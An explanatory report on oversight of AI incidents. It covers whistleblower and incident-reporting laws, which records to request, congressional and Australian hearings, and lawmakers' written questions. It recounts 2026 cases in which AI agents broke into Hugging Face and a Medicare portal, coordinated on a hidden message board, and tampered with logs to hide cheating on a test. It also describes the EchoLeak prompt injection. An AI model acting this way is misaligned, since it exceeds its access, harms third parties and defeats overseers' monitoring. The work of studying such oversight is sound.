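Researchers can test a released AI model in much the same way, but they cannot see what an unreleased one does in a developer's internal tests. Outsiders could supply leads in 2026 because the agents had left traces outside the developer's own systems. For example, Hugging Face detected the July break-in, and researchers found edits on a German wiki.

### Legal protection for AI whistleblowers

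California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects employees of frontier developers who report dangers, if their work involves assessing or managing the risk of serious incidents. They may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee describes catastrophic risks as those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Developers may not use contracts to prevent protected disclosures, and McGuireWoods (2025) notes that they must also maintain internal reporting processes.

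This test is hard to meet for someone who notices a problem early. An OpenAI employee who wanted to report the agents' message board in June 2026 would have had to decide whether a few notes passed between agents pointed to a danger on that scale. The act does not protect an employee who gives documents to a newspaper, as Haugen did. It also appears to leave out staff at outside testing firms such as Irregular. California's general whistleblower law covers more employees, but mainly when they report something illegal, and much of what worries people about AI is legal.

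The AI Act extends the EU's whistleblower rules to breaches of the Act, and those rules also cover people who work for contractors and suppliers. The AI Office accepts anonymous reports. But the rules work through the national laws of EU countries, so they probably offer little protection to an employee in San Francisco whose American employer wants to fire them.

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a US federal bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would fill some of these gaps. It would protect employees and contractors who tell regulators or Congress about AI dangers and security flaws, and prevent companies from using employment agreements to remove that protection.

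### Mandatory incident reports

An incident report can give officials a lead without anyone having to risk their career, if the law covers the right incidents.

| Law | What developers must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | "Critical safety incidents", mostly involving death, injury or catastrophic harm | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
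| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours |
| The EU's AI Act | "Serious incidents", such as deaths, serious damage to property or disruption of critical infrastructure | Without undue delay; the EU's code of practice sets limits of 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) lists three of the incidents that developers must report under California's act. These are harm from a catastrophic risk, a loss of control of a model that causes death or injury, and theft of or tampering with a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) that causes death or injury. None of the break-ins in summer 2026 is known to have hurt anyone, so they probably did not meet any of these definitions. Developers must also report a model that deceives them to get around controls,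 but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Lawyers could disagree about whether OpenAI's agents met that definition.

The EU's code comes closer to covering the summer's events because it sets a five-day limit for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches involving a model. That seems to include the break-in at Hugging Face but not the wiki episode.

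California's 15-day reporting deadline starts when the developer discovers the incident, so it would not have made Anthropic notice its April break-in any sooner. A developer that rarely reviews its transcripts will find few incidents to report.

According to Counsel Stack, an incident report to California must include only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the model was in internal use. These details are enough for an official to request the right transcript, but not to establish what went wrong. Members of the public can also file reports, so a victim does not have to wait for the developer. The state may share reports with its legislature and the federal government, but the reports are exempt from California's public records law.

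Officials may also get leads from reports that developers must file even when no incident has occurred. According to the California Legislature's analysis of SB 53, large developers must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. Officials could learn from these summaries about assessments of models that the public has never seen.

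California has not yet published a count of the incident reports it has received. Its first summary, due in 2027, will be anonymised and aggregated, so it will not show which developers filed reports. Only the state attorney general can enforce the law, and the maximum penalty, including for false statements, is $1 million per violation, which a large developer could easily afford.

### What to request after an AI incident

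Once officials know that an incident happened, they need to know which records to request. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sets out what an investigator needs to explain an agent's behaviour. It refers to the system prompt, which is the developer's standing instructions to a model, and to scaffolding, which is the software that connects the model to its tools.

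| Type of record | What to request by name | What it helps to explain |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | System prompts, user prompts, outside material the agent read, its written reasoning, its responses and actions, scaffolding logs, timestamps | What the agent was told, what it saw and what it did, in order |
| System documentation | The exact model version and settings, training methods, test results, safety measures, and a log of changes to the model and scaffolding | Whether a recent change caused the problem, and how to reproduce it |
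| Tool information | Each tool and its version, what the agent could do with it, how the agent got access, the tool's state before and after, any errors | Whether the agent had more access than it needed, or a tool failed |

The researchers illustrate this with EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that made Copilot reveal confidential data. Microsoft fixed the flaw after security researchers reported it, but the public notices did not explain why Copilot had followed the instructions. It might have misclassified the hidden text as a request from its user, or identified the text as malicious and followed it anyway. Its scaffolding had also failed to filter the email. To tell these explanations apart and judge whether the fix was adequate, an investigator would need the email, the intermediate prompts,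 Copilot's written reasoning and outputs, and the documentation for its defences before and after the fix.

Written reasoning can be misleading, as Anthropic found when it reversed its view of its own incidents. Officials should therefore also request the exact model version, settings and scaffolding code, which would let someone re-run the incident under different conditions.

Officials also need to act quickly. Ezell and colleagues report that in 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its usage policies. Both Anthropic and OpenAI let some approved customers opt out of storage altogether. Developers may keep records of their own tests for longer; Anthropic still had its January transcripts in August. But an official who learns of an incident in a customer's system two months after it happens may be too late, so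 the first request should be to preserve the records.

The researchers designed their list to explain what an agent did, but officials usually also want to know what the company's staff knew and decided. To learn that, they should add monitoring alerts, internal messages, incident reviews and correspondence with outside testing firms to the list. Working from OpenAI's published account, for example, an official could ask for every alert, message and note from 27 June 2026 about the decision to let the ExploitGym test continue, and for the names of the people who made that decision.

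## Public hearings

On 30 September 2026, a subcommittee of the Senate Homeland Security Committee held a hearing on attacks by AI agents. Its Republican chair, Josh Hawley, invited Sam Altman, who declined (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). The senators therefore could not ask him at the hearing who let the ExploitGym test continue on 27 June. They heard instead from outside experts, who could describe what the agents had done but could not answer for OpenAI.

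Chris Painter, the president of METR, testified that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents. Roughly 1,200 had joined the message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had taken part in the break-in at Hugging Face. The agents had also spent days trying to hide that they were cheating on the test, partly by interfering with logs. This testimony was specific and useful, but METR was one of the organisations OpenAI had brought in after the break-in, so most of the fact-finding had happened before the hearing and separately from it.

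### How a hearing works

A congressional hearing usually has four stages, and information can be lost at each one. The committee picks witnesses, each witness gives a prepared statement, members take turns asking questions, and they later send further questions in writing.

Committees like to invite chief executives, who attract cameras and have the authority to make promises, but a chief executive is often a poor source on a particular incident. On 5 July, the people leading OpenAI's incident response still had not heard about the message board. Altman may have known even less that day, and he could truthfully have told the senators so. The on-call staff would make better witnesses on the decision of 27 June, but a company is unlikely to volunteer them for televised questioning, and the committee would first have to learn their names.

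In *How Are Politicians Informed?* (2023), Pamela Ban, Ju Yeon Park and Hye Young You studied how congressional committees choose witnesses, using records of 74,082 hearings and 755,540 witnesses from 1960 to 2018. They found that some kinds of witness offer much more analysis than others, and that partisan considerations affect whom committees invite. They judged analysis by the language of the testimony, so a fluent witness with the wrong facts could still score well.

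Companies also influence who testifies, because a witness can decline an invitation that isn't backed by a subpoena. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. An Australian Senate inquiry then asked the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, to appear in Canberra on 1 October. Its chair, Sarah Hanson-Young, said that "this can't all be done behind closed doors". Neither man attended. *Altman and Amodei will skip Australia's Senate inquiry on AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that both companies cited the short notice and that Anthropic asked for another date. OpenAI sent its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, to a different parliamentary committee, which met in Sydney on 6 October.

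Neither Altman nor Amodei testified at the hearings in Washington, Canberra or Sydney that autumn. Pearlman (2026), in *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, reports that Altman declined to appear in Sydney. Stan reports that the Sydney committee never asked him, so Pearlman may have meant the Senate's invitation. Altman had been willing to talk less formally, and in late July he was meeting US senators about OpenAI's upcoming models, as Rozen (2026) reports in *OpenAI's Sam Altman discusses rogue agent and new AI models*.

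Lawsuits may partly explain why OpenAI sent an executive to Sydney but not to Washington. The day before the US Senate hearing, a group called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI in California over the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit", but the group's lawyers could have quoted anything Altman told the senators. In Australia, parliamentary privilege largely prevents litigants from using a witness's evidence to a committee in court. This explanation is only a guess, and Altman may simply have wanted to avoid a hostile audience. Still, legal protection like Australia's probably makes witnesses more forthcoming but false answers harder to punish.

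Witnesses in Congress normally submit a written statement in advance and summarise it aloud in about five minutes. Lawyers review these statements carefully, so they are less likely than improvised answers to contain outright falsehoods. The bigger problem is that the company decides which subjects to raise. In Sydney, Kwon began with an apology and told the committee that OpenAI would now notify affected organisations immediately, was reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025, and would do more monitoring while training new models. A later committee can check whether OpenAI kept those commitments, but none of them explains how the agent got out. Committees could get more from prepared statements by telling witnesses beforehand which questions they must answer.

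Members then question the witness in turn, usually for five minutes each in the House. The answers count against that time, so a long-winded witness can use up most of it. A committee of 20 members has 100 minutes, but no member can spend more than five on a subject unless colleagues give up their turns. A member might want to know whether a test raised an alert, who saw it, what they decided, and what they knew when they decided. If each exchange takes a minute and a half, time runs out during the last answer, which is the most important. House rules allow committees to set aside longer periods for chosen members or for staff, which would suit technical subjects much better.

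Members also use their time for purposes other than fact-finding. Near the end of Kwon's testimony, an opposition MP, Andrew Hastie, asked him for a 60-second "elevator pitch" to persuade Australian parents and workers of the benefits of AI. In Washington, several senators debated whether stricter safeguards would let China get ahead, which is a serious question but has little to do with what OpenAI knew in June.

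Park's *When Do Politicians Grandstand?* (2021) measured grandstanding in 12,820 House committee hearings between 1997 and 2016. Park had people rate a sample of members' statements on whether they sought information or sent a political message, then trained software on those ratings to score the rest. Members with less power over legislation grandstand more, such as minority-party members when the other party controls both Congress and the presidency. This is a problem for inquiries into AI, because the members who can't issue subpoenas, and so depend most on asking good questions, also have the most reason to make speeches. Speeches leave witnesses less time to answer, but Park did not test whether they also make the answers less accurate.

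Short questions can work very well when the witness knows the subject and wants to explain it. Senator Ruben Gallego asked Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, how far AI systems were from communicating in a form people could no longer clearly interpret. "Minus 12 months," Hobbhahn replied, explaining that researchers studying an OpenAI model the previous year had already seen partly non-English reasoning that they could not fully understand. Hobbhahn had every reason to be clear because he had come to warn the senators about this kind of problem, while an executive asked the same question about their company's newest model would have had more to lose.

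The last stage is for questions that members had no time to ask or the witness could not answer. Congress calls these "questions for the record", and Australian committees call them "questions on notice". A company can look up the facts before it replies, so its answers may be better than those at the hearing. But the answers arrive after most of the audience has left, and a member who receives an evasive reply cannot follow up on the spot.

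Hawley also asked OpenAI for written answers, but they were due the day after his hearing. *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he had sent the company 16 questions with a deadline of 1 October. *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman to Skip Congressional Hearing* (Jha, 2026) reports that Hawley said OpenAI had agreed to answer lawmakers in writing but would not send Altman. If the hearing had been held two weeks after the deadline, the senators could have asked Painter and Hobbhahn whether the answers made sense.

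### What the studies of hearings measured

In *Efficacy of Congressional Oversight*, Ban and Hill (2025) tested whether hearings change what government agencies do. They looked at improper payments, which are payments that an agency should not have made or made in the wrong amount, such as a US Medicare payment for treatment that an audit later finds unnecessary. Both parties want fewer of these payments, and agencies estimate the rate by auditing a sample, so Ban and Hill could compare many agencies over many years on the same scale. They matched the rates with records of which agencies' officials had testified to Congress about the problem.

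An agency's improper payment rate fell slightly, on average, in the years after one of its officials testified. The average effect of a hearing was about a tenth of the 1% one-year fall that the White House budget office once called a success in a single programme. Among all the programmes that had to audit their payments, however, the average rate rose from 4.0% in 2005 to 5.9% in 2021, despite scores of hearings and five new laws.

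Committees do not choose agencies at random, so the agencies that testified might have improved without a hearing. Ban and Hill checked whether earlier changes in an agency's payment rate predicted a hearing and found no sign that they did. This weakens the objection but, as they acknowledge, does not rule it out.

The reported rate went up in the year of the hearing. After reading transcripts, the researchers concluded that agencies had probably started looking harder and found errors they had previously missed, rather than got worse. If an agency reported 4.0% before a hearing, 4.4% in the year of the hearing and 3.9% two years later, a critic who looked only at the first two figures would wrongly conclude that the hearing had done harm.

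The same could easily happen with AI. If a hearing prompts a developer to search its transcripts properly, it will find more incidents, as Anthropic did when it prepared material for METR. A legislature that treats the higher number as proof of worse conduct gives other developers a reason not to search.

Feinstein's *Congress in the Administrative State* (2017) found a larger effect using a much broader measure. Feinstein collected 14,431 criticisms of federal agencies, or "infractions", from inspectors general, the Government Accountability Office (Congress's audit office) and newspaper editorials, then recorded whether Congress held a hearing on each one within a year and whether it recurred the next year. Infractions that received a hearing were 18.5% less likely to recur than similar ones that did not. Agencies committed an average of 656 infractions a year, and Feinstein estimated that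 hearings prevented 47 a year from recurring.

An infraction can disappear from this dataset because the agency fixed the problem, because editorial writers lost interest, or because the agency got better at hiding it. This weakness is tolerable in a study of whether Congress influences agencies, but it is a big one for someone who wants to know whether hearings produce the truth.

One of Feinstein's examples does involve better information. After failures of Firestone tyres killed more than a hundred people, Congress ordered the road-safety regulator to build a system for manufacturers to report accident claims by mid-2002. The regulator was slow to do so. In February 2002, members of a House subcommittee criticised its head at a hearing, and nine months later the first part of the system was finished. Two years after that, the regulator issued its first recall based on the new data. The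 hearing seems to have sped up work on the system that found defective tyres, although the hearing itself found none.

MacDonald examined how often hearings scrutinise agencies at all in *The Rise and Fall of Congressional Oversight of the Bureaucracy*. The study covers more than 2,700 hearings that the House Energy and Commerce Committee held between 1969 and 2018 for purposes other than considering a bill. MacDonald read the chair's opening statement in a sample of 365.

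| Main purpose of the hearing | Share of the sample |
|---|---|
| Scrutinising an agency's decisions | 46% |
| Learning about a problem, without looking at any agency | 45% |
| Learning about a problem, with an agency's conduct as a side issue | 7% |
| Praising a government programme | 2% |

The committee's scrutiny of agencies began to decline in the late 1980s and dropped sharply in 1995, when Republicans took control of the House and all House committees lost many of their staff. The 45% doesn't measure wasted time, because MacDonald was studying oversight of the government and that group could include even a very thorough hearing that questioned companies about a dangerous product.

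Most of this research is about government agencies. It measures what agencies did after hearings, or what members and witnesses talked about, and none of it tests whether the answers were true. Some of the findings should still apply to companies. Five-minute rounds and speeches leave little time to question any witness, whether from a company or an agency. Companies may also look harder for problems they expect to be asked about.

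Companies are harder to pressure in a hearing than agencies are. Agencies get their money and powers from Congress, and their officials know that they will have to come back. A company can decline, as OpenAI did. Feinstein argues that hearings work because of an implicit threat of legislation, and companies can face that threat too. Australia's government was already considering mandatory reporting of AI incidents when Kwon testified, and both OpenAI and Anthropic told the Sydney committee that they would welcome it. Developers plausibly take hearings more seriously where a new law looks likely, but two hearings in two countries are not enough to show that they do.

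### The tobacco executives

The best-known case of documents later contradicting company testimony is from 1994. On 14 April, the chief executives of seven American tobacco companies testified under oath to the health subcommittee of the House committee that MacDonald studied. Representative Ron Wyden asked each of them whether nicotine was addictive, and all seven said they believed it was not.

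The tobacco companies' answers were wrong on the science, and the subcommittee could tell without secret documents because the US Surgeon General had concluded in 1988 that nicotine was addictive. But the members could not establish during the hearing what the companies themselves had known.

That began to come out within weeks. A paralegal named Merrell Williams had secretly copied thousands of pages from Brown & Williamson, one of the seven companies, and newspapers started reporting on them in May 1994. In a 1963 memo, the company's general counsel had written that it was "in the business of selling nicotine, an addictive drug". Stanton Glantz, a professor at the University of California, San Francisco, received a set of the papers from an anonymous sender and published an analysis with colleagues in 1995. Lawsuits by American states then forced millions more pages into public archives.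 In 2006, a federal judge, Gladys Kessler, ruled that the companies had deceived the public for decades about the dangers of smoking, including addiction.

Even so, the memo does not prove that Brown & Williamson's chief executive lied. It was 31 years old when he testified, and he had spoken only about his own beliefs, so a prosecutor would have had to show what he actually believed. Wyden's question made good television, but nobody could check the answer. A question about research would have been harder to evade, such as whether the company had ever tested if animals would work to obtain nicotine, and what it found.

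Philip Morris had run that kind of experiment in the early 1980s. One of its scientists, Victor DeNoble, had found that rats would press a lever to get nicotine, but a confidentiality agreement kept him from talking about it. At the April hearing, Philip Morris's chief executive agreed under questioning to release him from it, and DeNoble testified two weeks later. The executives' opinions about addiction were almost no use as evidence, but one executive's public promise gave the subcommittee a witness who had done the research.

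Contrary evidence can take much longer to appear. British MPs questioned the head of the Post Office in 2015 about its faulty accounting software, but the public did not learn how misleading the company's assurances had been until years later.

### How AI executives' testimony has held up

AI executives have not been caught giving testimony like the tobacco industry's. Some of their statements have proved largely accurate, and the weaker ones are more often incomplete than false.

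When Altman first testified to the US Senate, on 16 May 2023, he said that OpenAI had waited more than six months after training GPT-4 to deploy it. This was true of OpenAI's own release. Training ended in August 2022, according to the company's technical documents, and OpenAI released the model to the public in March 2023. But in 2024 Microsoft, OpenAI's main partner, acknowledged that in late 2022 it had included results from an early version of the model in small tests of its Bing search engine in India. A senator could have uncovered this by asking whether anyone outside OpenAI had tested the model on users before March, but in May 2023 no senator had reason to ask.

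Altman also told the senators that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to do so in the next six months. The statement appears to have been true, since OpenAI announced in May 2024 that it had only recently started training its next frontier model, and GPT-5 came out in August 2025. The Wall Street Journal later reported that the company had begun a training run in mid-2023, partly to test a design for GPT-4's successor. Altman had not denied that OpenAI was doing preparatory work, but anyone who took him to mean that it had paused work on more powerful models would have been mistaken.

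Forecasts need a different kind of check because they are neither true nor false when the witness makes them. In July 2023, Amodei warned a Senate subcommittee of a substantial risk that AI would enable many more people to carry out large-scale biological attacks within two to three years. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would meaningfully help people with basic technical training build biological weapons. This precaution doesn't prove that the forecast came true, but it suggests that Amodei was reporting a real concern, since his company later bore the expense of acting on it.

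Kwon's testimony in Sydney is the most useful test so far, because it can be checked against government records that became public seven weeks later. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) gives his main answers. On 23 November, at Senator Fatima Payman's request, a minister released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the Medicare break-in, including messages from Services Australia, the government agency that runs the portal. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) arranges these records into a timeline.

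| What Kwon told the committee | What the timeline shows | How well the answer holds up |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI delayed because it "wanted to understand more of the facts" | OpenAI's security team had documented the break-in by 12 August and emailed Services Australia on 10 September | Possible, but the timeline does not show what OpenAI learned in those four weeks |
| OpenAI needed to make sure it went through "all the right channels" | The email went to an address for tip-offs from the public, and staff noticed it almost 36 hours later | True, and a fair admission |
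| Services Australia might not have discovered the break-in without the email | The agency started investigating after it read the email and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September | Well supported |
| The break-in was accidental | The agent had already tried and failed to get non-public data from another government body before it turned to the Medicare portal | True of what OpenAI intended, but a poor description of what the agent did |

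Kwon's testimony was fairly reliable. His admissions were accurate, including one that reflected badly on the Australian government's security. Outsiders can't confirm his explanation for the delay, which was the answer that helped OpenAI most. To check it, the committee would need OpenAI's internal messages sent between 12 August and 10 September.

The emails also show that OpenAI was responsible for only part of the delay. The prime minister's office learned of the break-in nine days after OpenAI wrote to Services Australia, and for much of that time the government already had the information. OpenAI's email described a "security vulnerability" that its model had found, which may have made the email look like an ordinary tip-off, but it also stated that the model had read parts of internal files and created a small test file on the server.

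Two of the answers in Sydney were about searches that might not have found everything. Kwon told the committee that OpenAI had found no incidents involving Australian websites beyond those already public. He added that it might find more, because the company was still working through about 50 petabytes of data. By then it had told more than 100 organisations around the world about incidents in which its agents had done things that nobody intended.

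Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, testified that his company had found no case of its models getting into Australian government systems without permission, "and we have looked". He carefully reported the result of a search without promising that no such case exists. His answer is more convincing than it would have been in July, before Anthropic widened its search.

Orr added that Anthropic would have told the government about a break-in "within a matter of days or sooner", which Pearlman calls an apparent dig at OpenAI. But a promise like this applies only once a company notices the incident, and Anthropic did not notice its January incident until August. A good follow-up question would have been how many days Anthropic then took to notify the organisation its model had broken into.

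### What hearings do well

Hearings put a company's position on record at a known date, in the words of a named person. This is very useful even when nobody can check the answer immediately. The Brown & Williamson memo was far more damaging because the company's chief executive had testified the opposite a few weeks earlier. Kwon's answer about Australian websites could become useful in the same way. If an older case comes to light, officials can ask whether OpenAI had already found it by 6 October. This only works if the question is narrow enough for evidence to contradict the answer, and many questions at hearings are not.

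Live questioning can also draw out admissions that a company would probably leave out of a written reply. Kwon agreed, when someone suggested it, that Services Australia might never have noticed the break-in. A lawyer drafting a letter would have had little reason to volunteer that, but an executive facing a committee in public has only a few seconds to respond, and agreeing with a true suggestion is often the least embarrassing choice.

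The attention around a hearing can lead companies to release information before any member asks for it. Facebook released two of its studies the night before its 2021 hearing. In the week before Kwon testified, OpenAI published an apology to Australians and disclosed that its search for other incidents was costing more than $500,000 a day and using around 7,000 specialised chips. The hearing was probably only part of the reason for OpenAI's disclosures. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, had revealed the Medicare break-in less than two weeks before it, and OpenAI would have been under pressure to explain itself anyway.

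Publicity can also make witnesses less candid. An engineer who might tell an investigator in private that a team ignored an alert would be much more guarded on live television, with colleagues watching and a lawsuit pending. Committees that want both candour and a public record can interview staff in private first, then question executives in public.

It also matters whether a committee gets documents before or after it questions witnesses. When the Sydney committee questioned Kwon, Services Australia had held OpenAI's email for almost four weeks. If members had seen the email and the agency's replies, they could have asked why OpenAI wrote to a public tip-off address, who had chosen the word "vulnerability", and what the security team had been doing since 12 August. The minister released the papers on 23 November, one week before the committee's deadline to report.

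## Written questions from lawmakers

Seven weeks before Hawley's hearing, House Democrats led by Greg Casar of Texas and Doris Matsui of California sent OpenAI written questions. Their letter of 10 August 2026, which Representative Casar's office (2026) released, had 29 signatures and 23 numbered questions, many in several parts. The lawmakers gave OpenAI two weeks to answer and asked it to publish its logs of the Hugging Face break-in. Representative Casar's office (2026) also released a similar letter to Anthropic, with 22 signatures, 17 questions and the same deadline.

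The signatories were in the minority party and could not compel a reply, but both companies sent one. Anthropic answered on the deadline, 24 August, and OpenAI answered a week later. On 2 September, Casar (2026) told OpenAI that its reply was "insufficient", and he used the same word about Anthropic's reply in a second letter (Casar, 2026).

### What the companies answered

The table sorts the answers according to Casar's two follow-up letters. Casar was looking for gaps, so the table may be a little harsh on the companies.

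| What the lawmakers asked | OpenAI's answer | Anthropic's answer |
|---|---|---|
| When did the incidents happen, and when did you find out? | Full on the main dates, by pointing to published reports | Full on the main dates |
| What were the models told to do, and how did they reason? | Partial: the reports describe the task prompt but do not reproduce it | Partial: a description of one model's reasoning |
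| Did you test your explanation in any way other than reading transcripts? | Not asked | Partial: it mentioned experiments but said little about the results |
| How often have models reached the internet without permission? | Evasive: a footnote mentioned earlier activities in May and June but did not count them | Not asked |
| How often in the past year did an internally deployed model act outside its limits? | Absent | Absent |
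| Will you release the logs? | Absent: it released none | Absent: it released none |

Questions about dates and which models were involved got the best answers. OpenAI's report of 26 August dates the first message on the agents' message board to 12 May and their first internet access to 26 May, and it identifies the main model as an internal research model called IM1, as Stanciuc notes. But the report had been public for five days when OpenAI replied, and the company would probably have published it without a letter from Congress. The reply also described plans to shut models down automatically, but The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026) points out that OpenAI had already announced them.

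Questions asking for counts of other incidents got the worst answers, and OpenAI withheld important information. Its security team had documented the Medicare break-in by 12 August, 19 days before the company replied to Casar. OpenAI also knew that its agents had used a German wiki as a message board in May. A proper answer to the question about the past year would have included both incidents, unless OpenAI read "internally deployed" very narrowly. The public learned of both from other people instead.

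OpenAI may not have been able to give an exact number in August, since it was still searching its records in October. It could have given the number it had found so far and explained which records it still had to search.

Anthropic's missing count is harder to judge. Sometime in August, its staff came across the transcripts that revealed a fourth incident, so they may not have known about it when the company replied. If Anthropic had assured Casar on 24 August that there were only three incidents, it would have been wrong, though it might have believed what it said.

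The lawmakers' most perceptive question was about Anthropic's explanation for the break-ins. In July the company had blamed a mistake in the test set-up, saying the models had believed they were in a simulation. The lawmakers cited Anthropic's own research, which had found that a model's written reasoning often leaves out what drives its behaviour. They asked whether the company had checked the explanation in some other way, such as re-running the tests under different conditions.

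Anthropic replied by letter that it had run follow-up experiments, but it gave few results and still wrote that Mythos 5 had "convinced itself that it was still in a simulation". In September it published the experiments and withdrew the explanation, so the lawmakers got a better answer from the publication than from the letter. They had found the weak point in the explanation weeks before Anthropic conceded it, without access to any transcripts.

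Casar's letters quote no reason from either company for withholding the logs. One likely reason is that logs of a successful break-in could help attackers, especially if some of the vulnerabilities still need fixing. The logs could also identify victims and provide evidence for lawsuits. The lawmakers made it easier to refuse by asking for public release and leaving no room for a private handover. When Senator Hawley requested documents about chatbots and children from AI companies in 2025, he invited them to discuss a confidentiality agreement with his staff, according to his office's *Hawley Expands Investigation, Demands Documents from Big Tech on AI Chatbot Policies* (2025). Companies that receive such an offer have less reason to refuse on grounds of secrecy.

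Even a direct answer can be impossible to check without the logs. Anthropic told the lawmakers that the safeguards on its public models "would have prevented the behavior identified in these three incidents". That may be true, but nobody outside the company could test it, as Casar objected.

Casar was not always fair to Anthropic. He wrote that he was asking question 4 "again", but his new question was whether anyone at Anthropic or Irregular had noticed unusual activity in the tests before 23 July. The original was whether anyone had warned the company that it was at risk of such an incident. An engineer who saw strange network traffic and told nobody would count under the new question but not under the old one. Casar also complained that Anthropic had not explained which tests its review of 141,006 runs covered. The August letter mentioned the review but did not include a question about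 what it covered. Both new questions were worth asking, but Anthropic can hardly be blamed for not having answered them already.

### How to word a question

Question 13 in the letter to OpenAI was the hardest to evade. Lawmakers asked how many times in the past year an internally deployed model had acted outside its authorised limits. They listed what should count, including using credentials the model had not been issued, evading monitoring and changing its own permissions. OpenAI had to say whether each case happened in training, in testing or in everyday internal use.

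OpenAI did not answer the question. Good wording makes a missing answer easy to see, though it can't force a company to reply. When senators asked Facebook in 2021 whether its research had ever found harm to young people, the company could write about screen time and seem to have responded. It is easier to tell whether a company has answered a question that asks for a number, and Casar needed only one sentence to point out that OpenAI had not given one.

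Several other questions in the letters were easier for the companies to evade. The table lists suggested tighter versions, the first of which combines two of Casar's own follow-up questions.

| What the lawmakers asked | How a company could avoid it | A tighter version |
|---|---|---|
| Did anyone warn Anthropic that it was at risk of such an incident? | Truthfully say no, if staff saw something odd but warned nobody | Before 23 July, did anyone at Anthropic or Irregular see unexpected network traffic from these tests, and who was responsible for reviewing the network logs? |
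| Have OpenAI's agents affected other companies in similar ways? | Leave out government portals and public websites | List every outside system that your agents entered or altered without permission in the past year, whoever owned it |
| Do you commit to guardrails that guarantee this will not happen again? | Stay silent, since no honest company could promise that | Which of the failures in your report have you fixed, on what date, and how did you test each fix? |
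| What does Anthropic still not know about each incident? | Describe general uncertainties about AI | Which transcripts from the past year have you not searched, and why? |

Specifying a time period in the question matters because companies otherwise choose their own. A developer that has reviewed only its tests since April can truthfully report no other incidents "in our review", and a reader may not notice that the review left out January. If the question specifies the past twelve months, the developer has to cover them or admit that it hasn't.

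Naming a record works even better, but officials have to know that the record exists. The lawmakers could not have asked for the 27 June alert on 10 August, because OpenAI did not publish that date until 26 August. An early letter is therefore best used to ask for dates, team names and a list of the records the company holds, and a second letter can ask for particular records on the list. One company's disclosures can also improve the questions for another. Casar's question about unusual activity at Anthropic came directly from OpenAI's admission that one of its teams had seen agents communicating in May.

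Asking a company what it does not know gives an honest respondent a safe way to admit ignorance. It also makes a dishonest answer riskier, because if the company leaves out a known gap and someone later finds an incident there, the omission looks deliberate. According to Casar, Anthropic did not fully answer this question. A list of the transcripts it had not searched might have revealed the set that contained the January incident, although Anthropic could only have listed the transcripts it knew it had missed.

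Long letters also let a company skip awkward questions and still send a reply that looks substantial. The 23 questions sent to OpenAI had 33 lettered sub-questions. Question 7 asked what OpenAI was doing to prevent another incident, whether it would guarantee that none happened, and whether it would keep pursuing AI that can improve itself. The company could answer the first part at length and ignore the rest, and it did roughly that.

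Blumenthal (2026) sent OpenAI a shorter letter on 9 September, with seven questions and a deadline of 24 September. In one question, he asked when the company's Safety and Security Committee, which advises its board, had learned of the break-ins, and which of the committee's recommendations, if any, OpenAI had rejected or not carried out. This is a very good question because he named a small group of people and asked for a date and specific records. An OpenAI employee had also told Time magazine that "related incidents have been happening for a while", and Blumenthal asked for a list of them.

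Other parts of his letter were weaker. He asked how OpenAI had failed to notice nearly 20,000 messages that its agents had posted on public websites, but four questions later he cited evidence that the company knew about the German site by June. OpenAI could correct the mistaken premise without explaining what it did after it noticed. He also asked why the company had released its GPT-6 Astra model when it knew the model was harder to monitor. The question is reasonable, but OpenAI could respond with a page of argument. It would have less room to argue if he requested the document in which it approved the release, with the name of whoever signed it.

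Lawmakers can also disagree about basic facts. Citing The New York Times, Blumenthal wrote that OpenAI had let METR and Redwood Research see data from a single week. Casar wrote that the two groups had six days of supervised access to data from 26 June to 13 July (18 days). Both may describe the same arrangement, but a company will readily use part of its reply to clear up the difference.

### The 2024 letter to OpenAI

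An earlier exchange with OpenAI shows how a company can answer yes to a question while changing its meaning. On 22 July 2024, five senators, led by Brian Schatz of Hawaii, sent the company 12 questions about its safety practices. Employees had complained that OpenAI rushed safety tests of its GPT-4o model and used restrictive exit agreements to keep departing staff quiet.

The senators asked whether OpenAI would honour its public commitment to spend 20% of its computing power on safety research. In 2023, the company had promised 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team working on how to control AI much smarter than people. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing people familiar with the matter, that the team had never received anything close to that. OpenAI replied to the senators before their deadline and reaffirmed a 20% commitment, but said it covered safety work across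 the whole company.

That is a much easier promise to keep, because the company can count routine safety testing of its products towards the total. The senators had asked about OpenAI's plans, and OpenAI responded by describing one. If they had asked how much computing power the original team had requested and received in each month since July 2023, OpenAI would have had to give figures or visibly decline.

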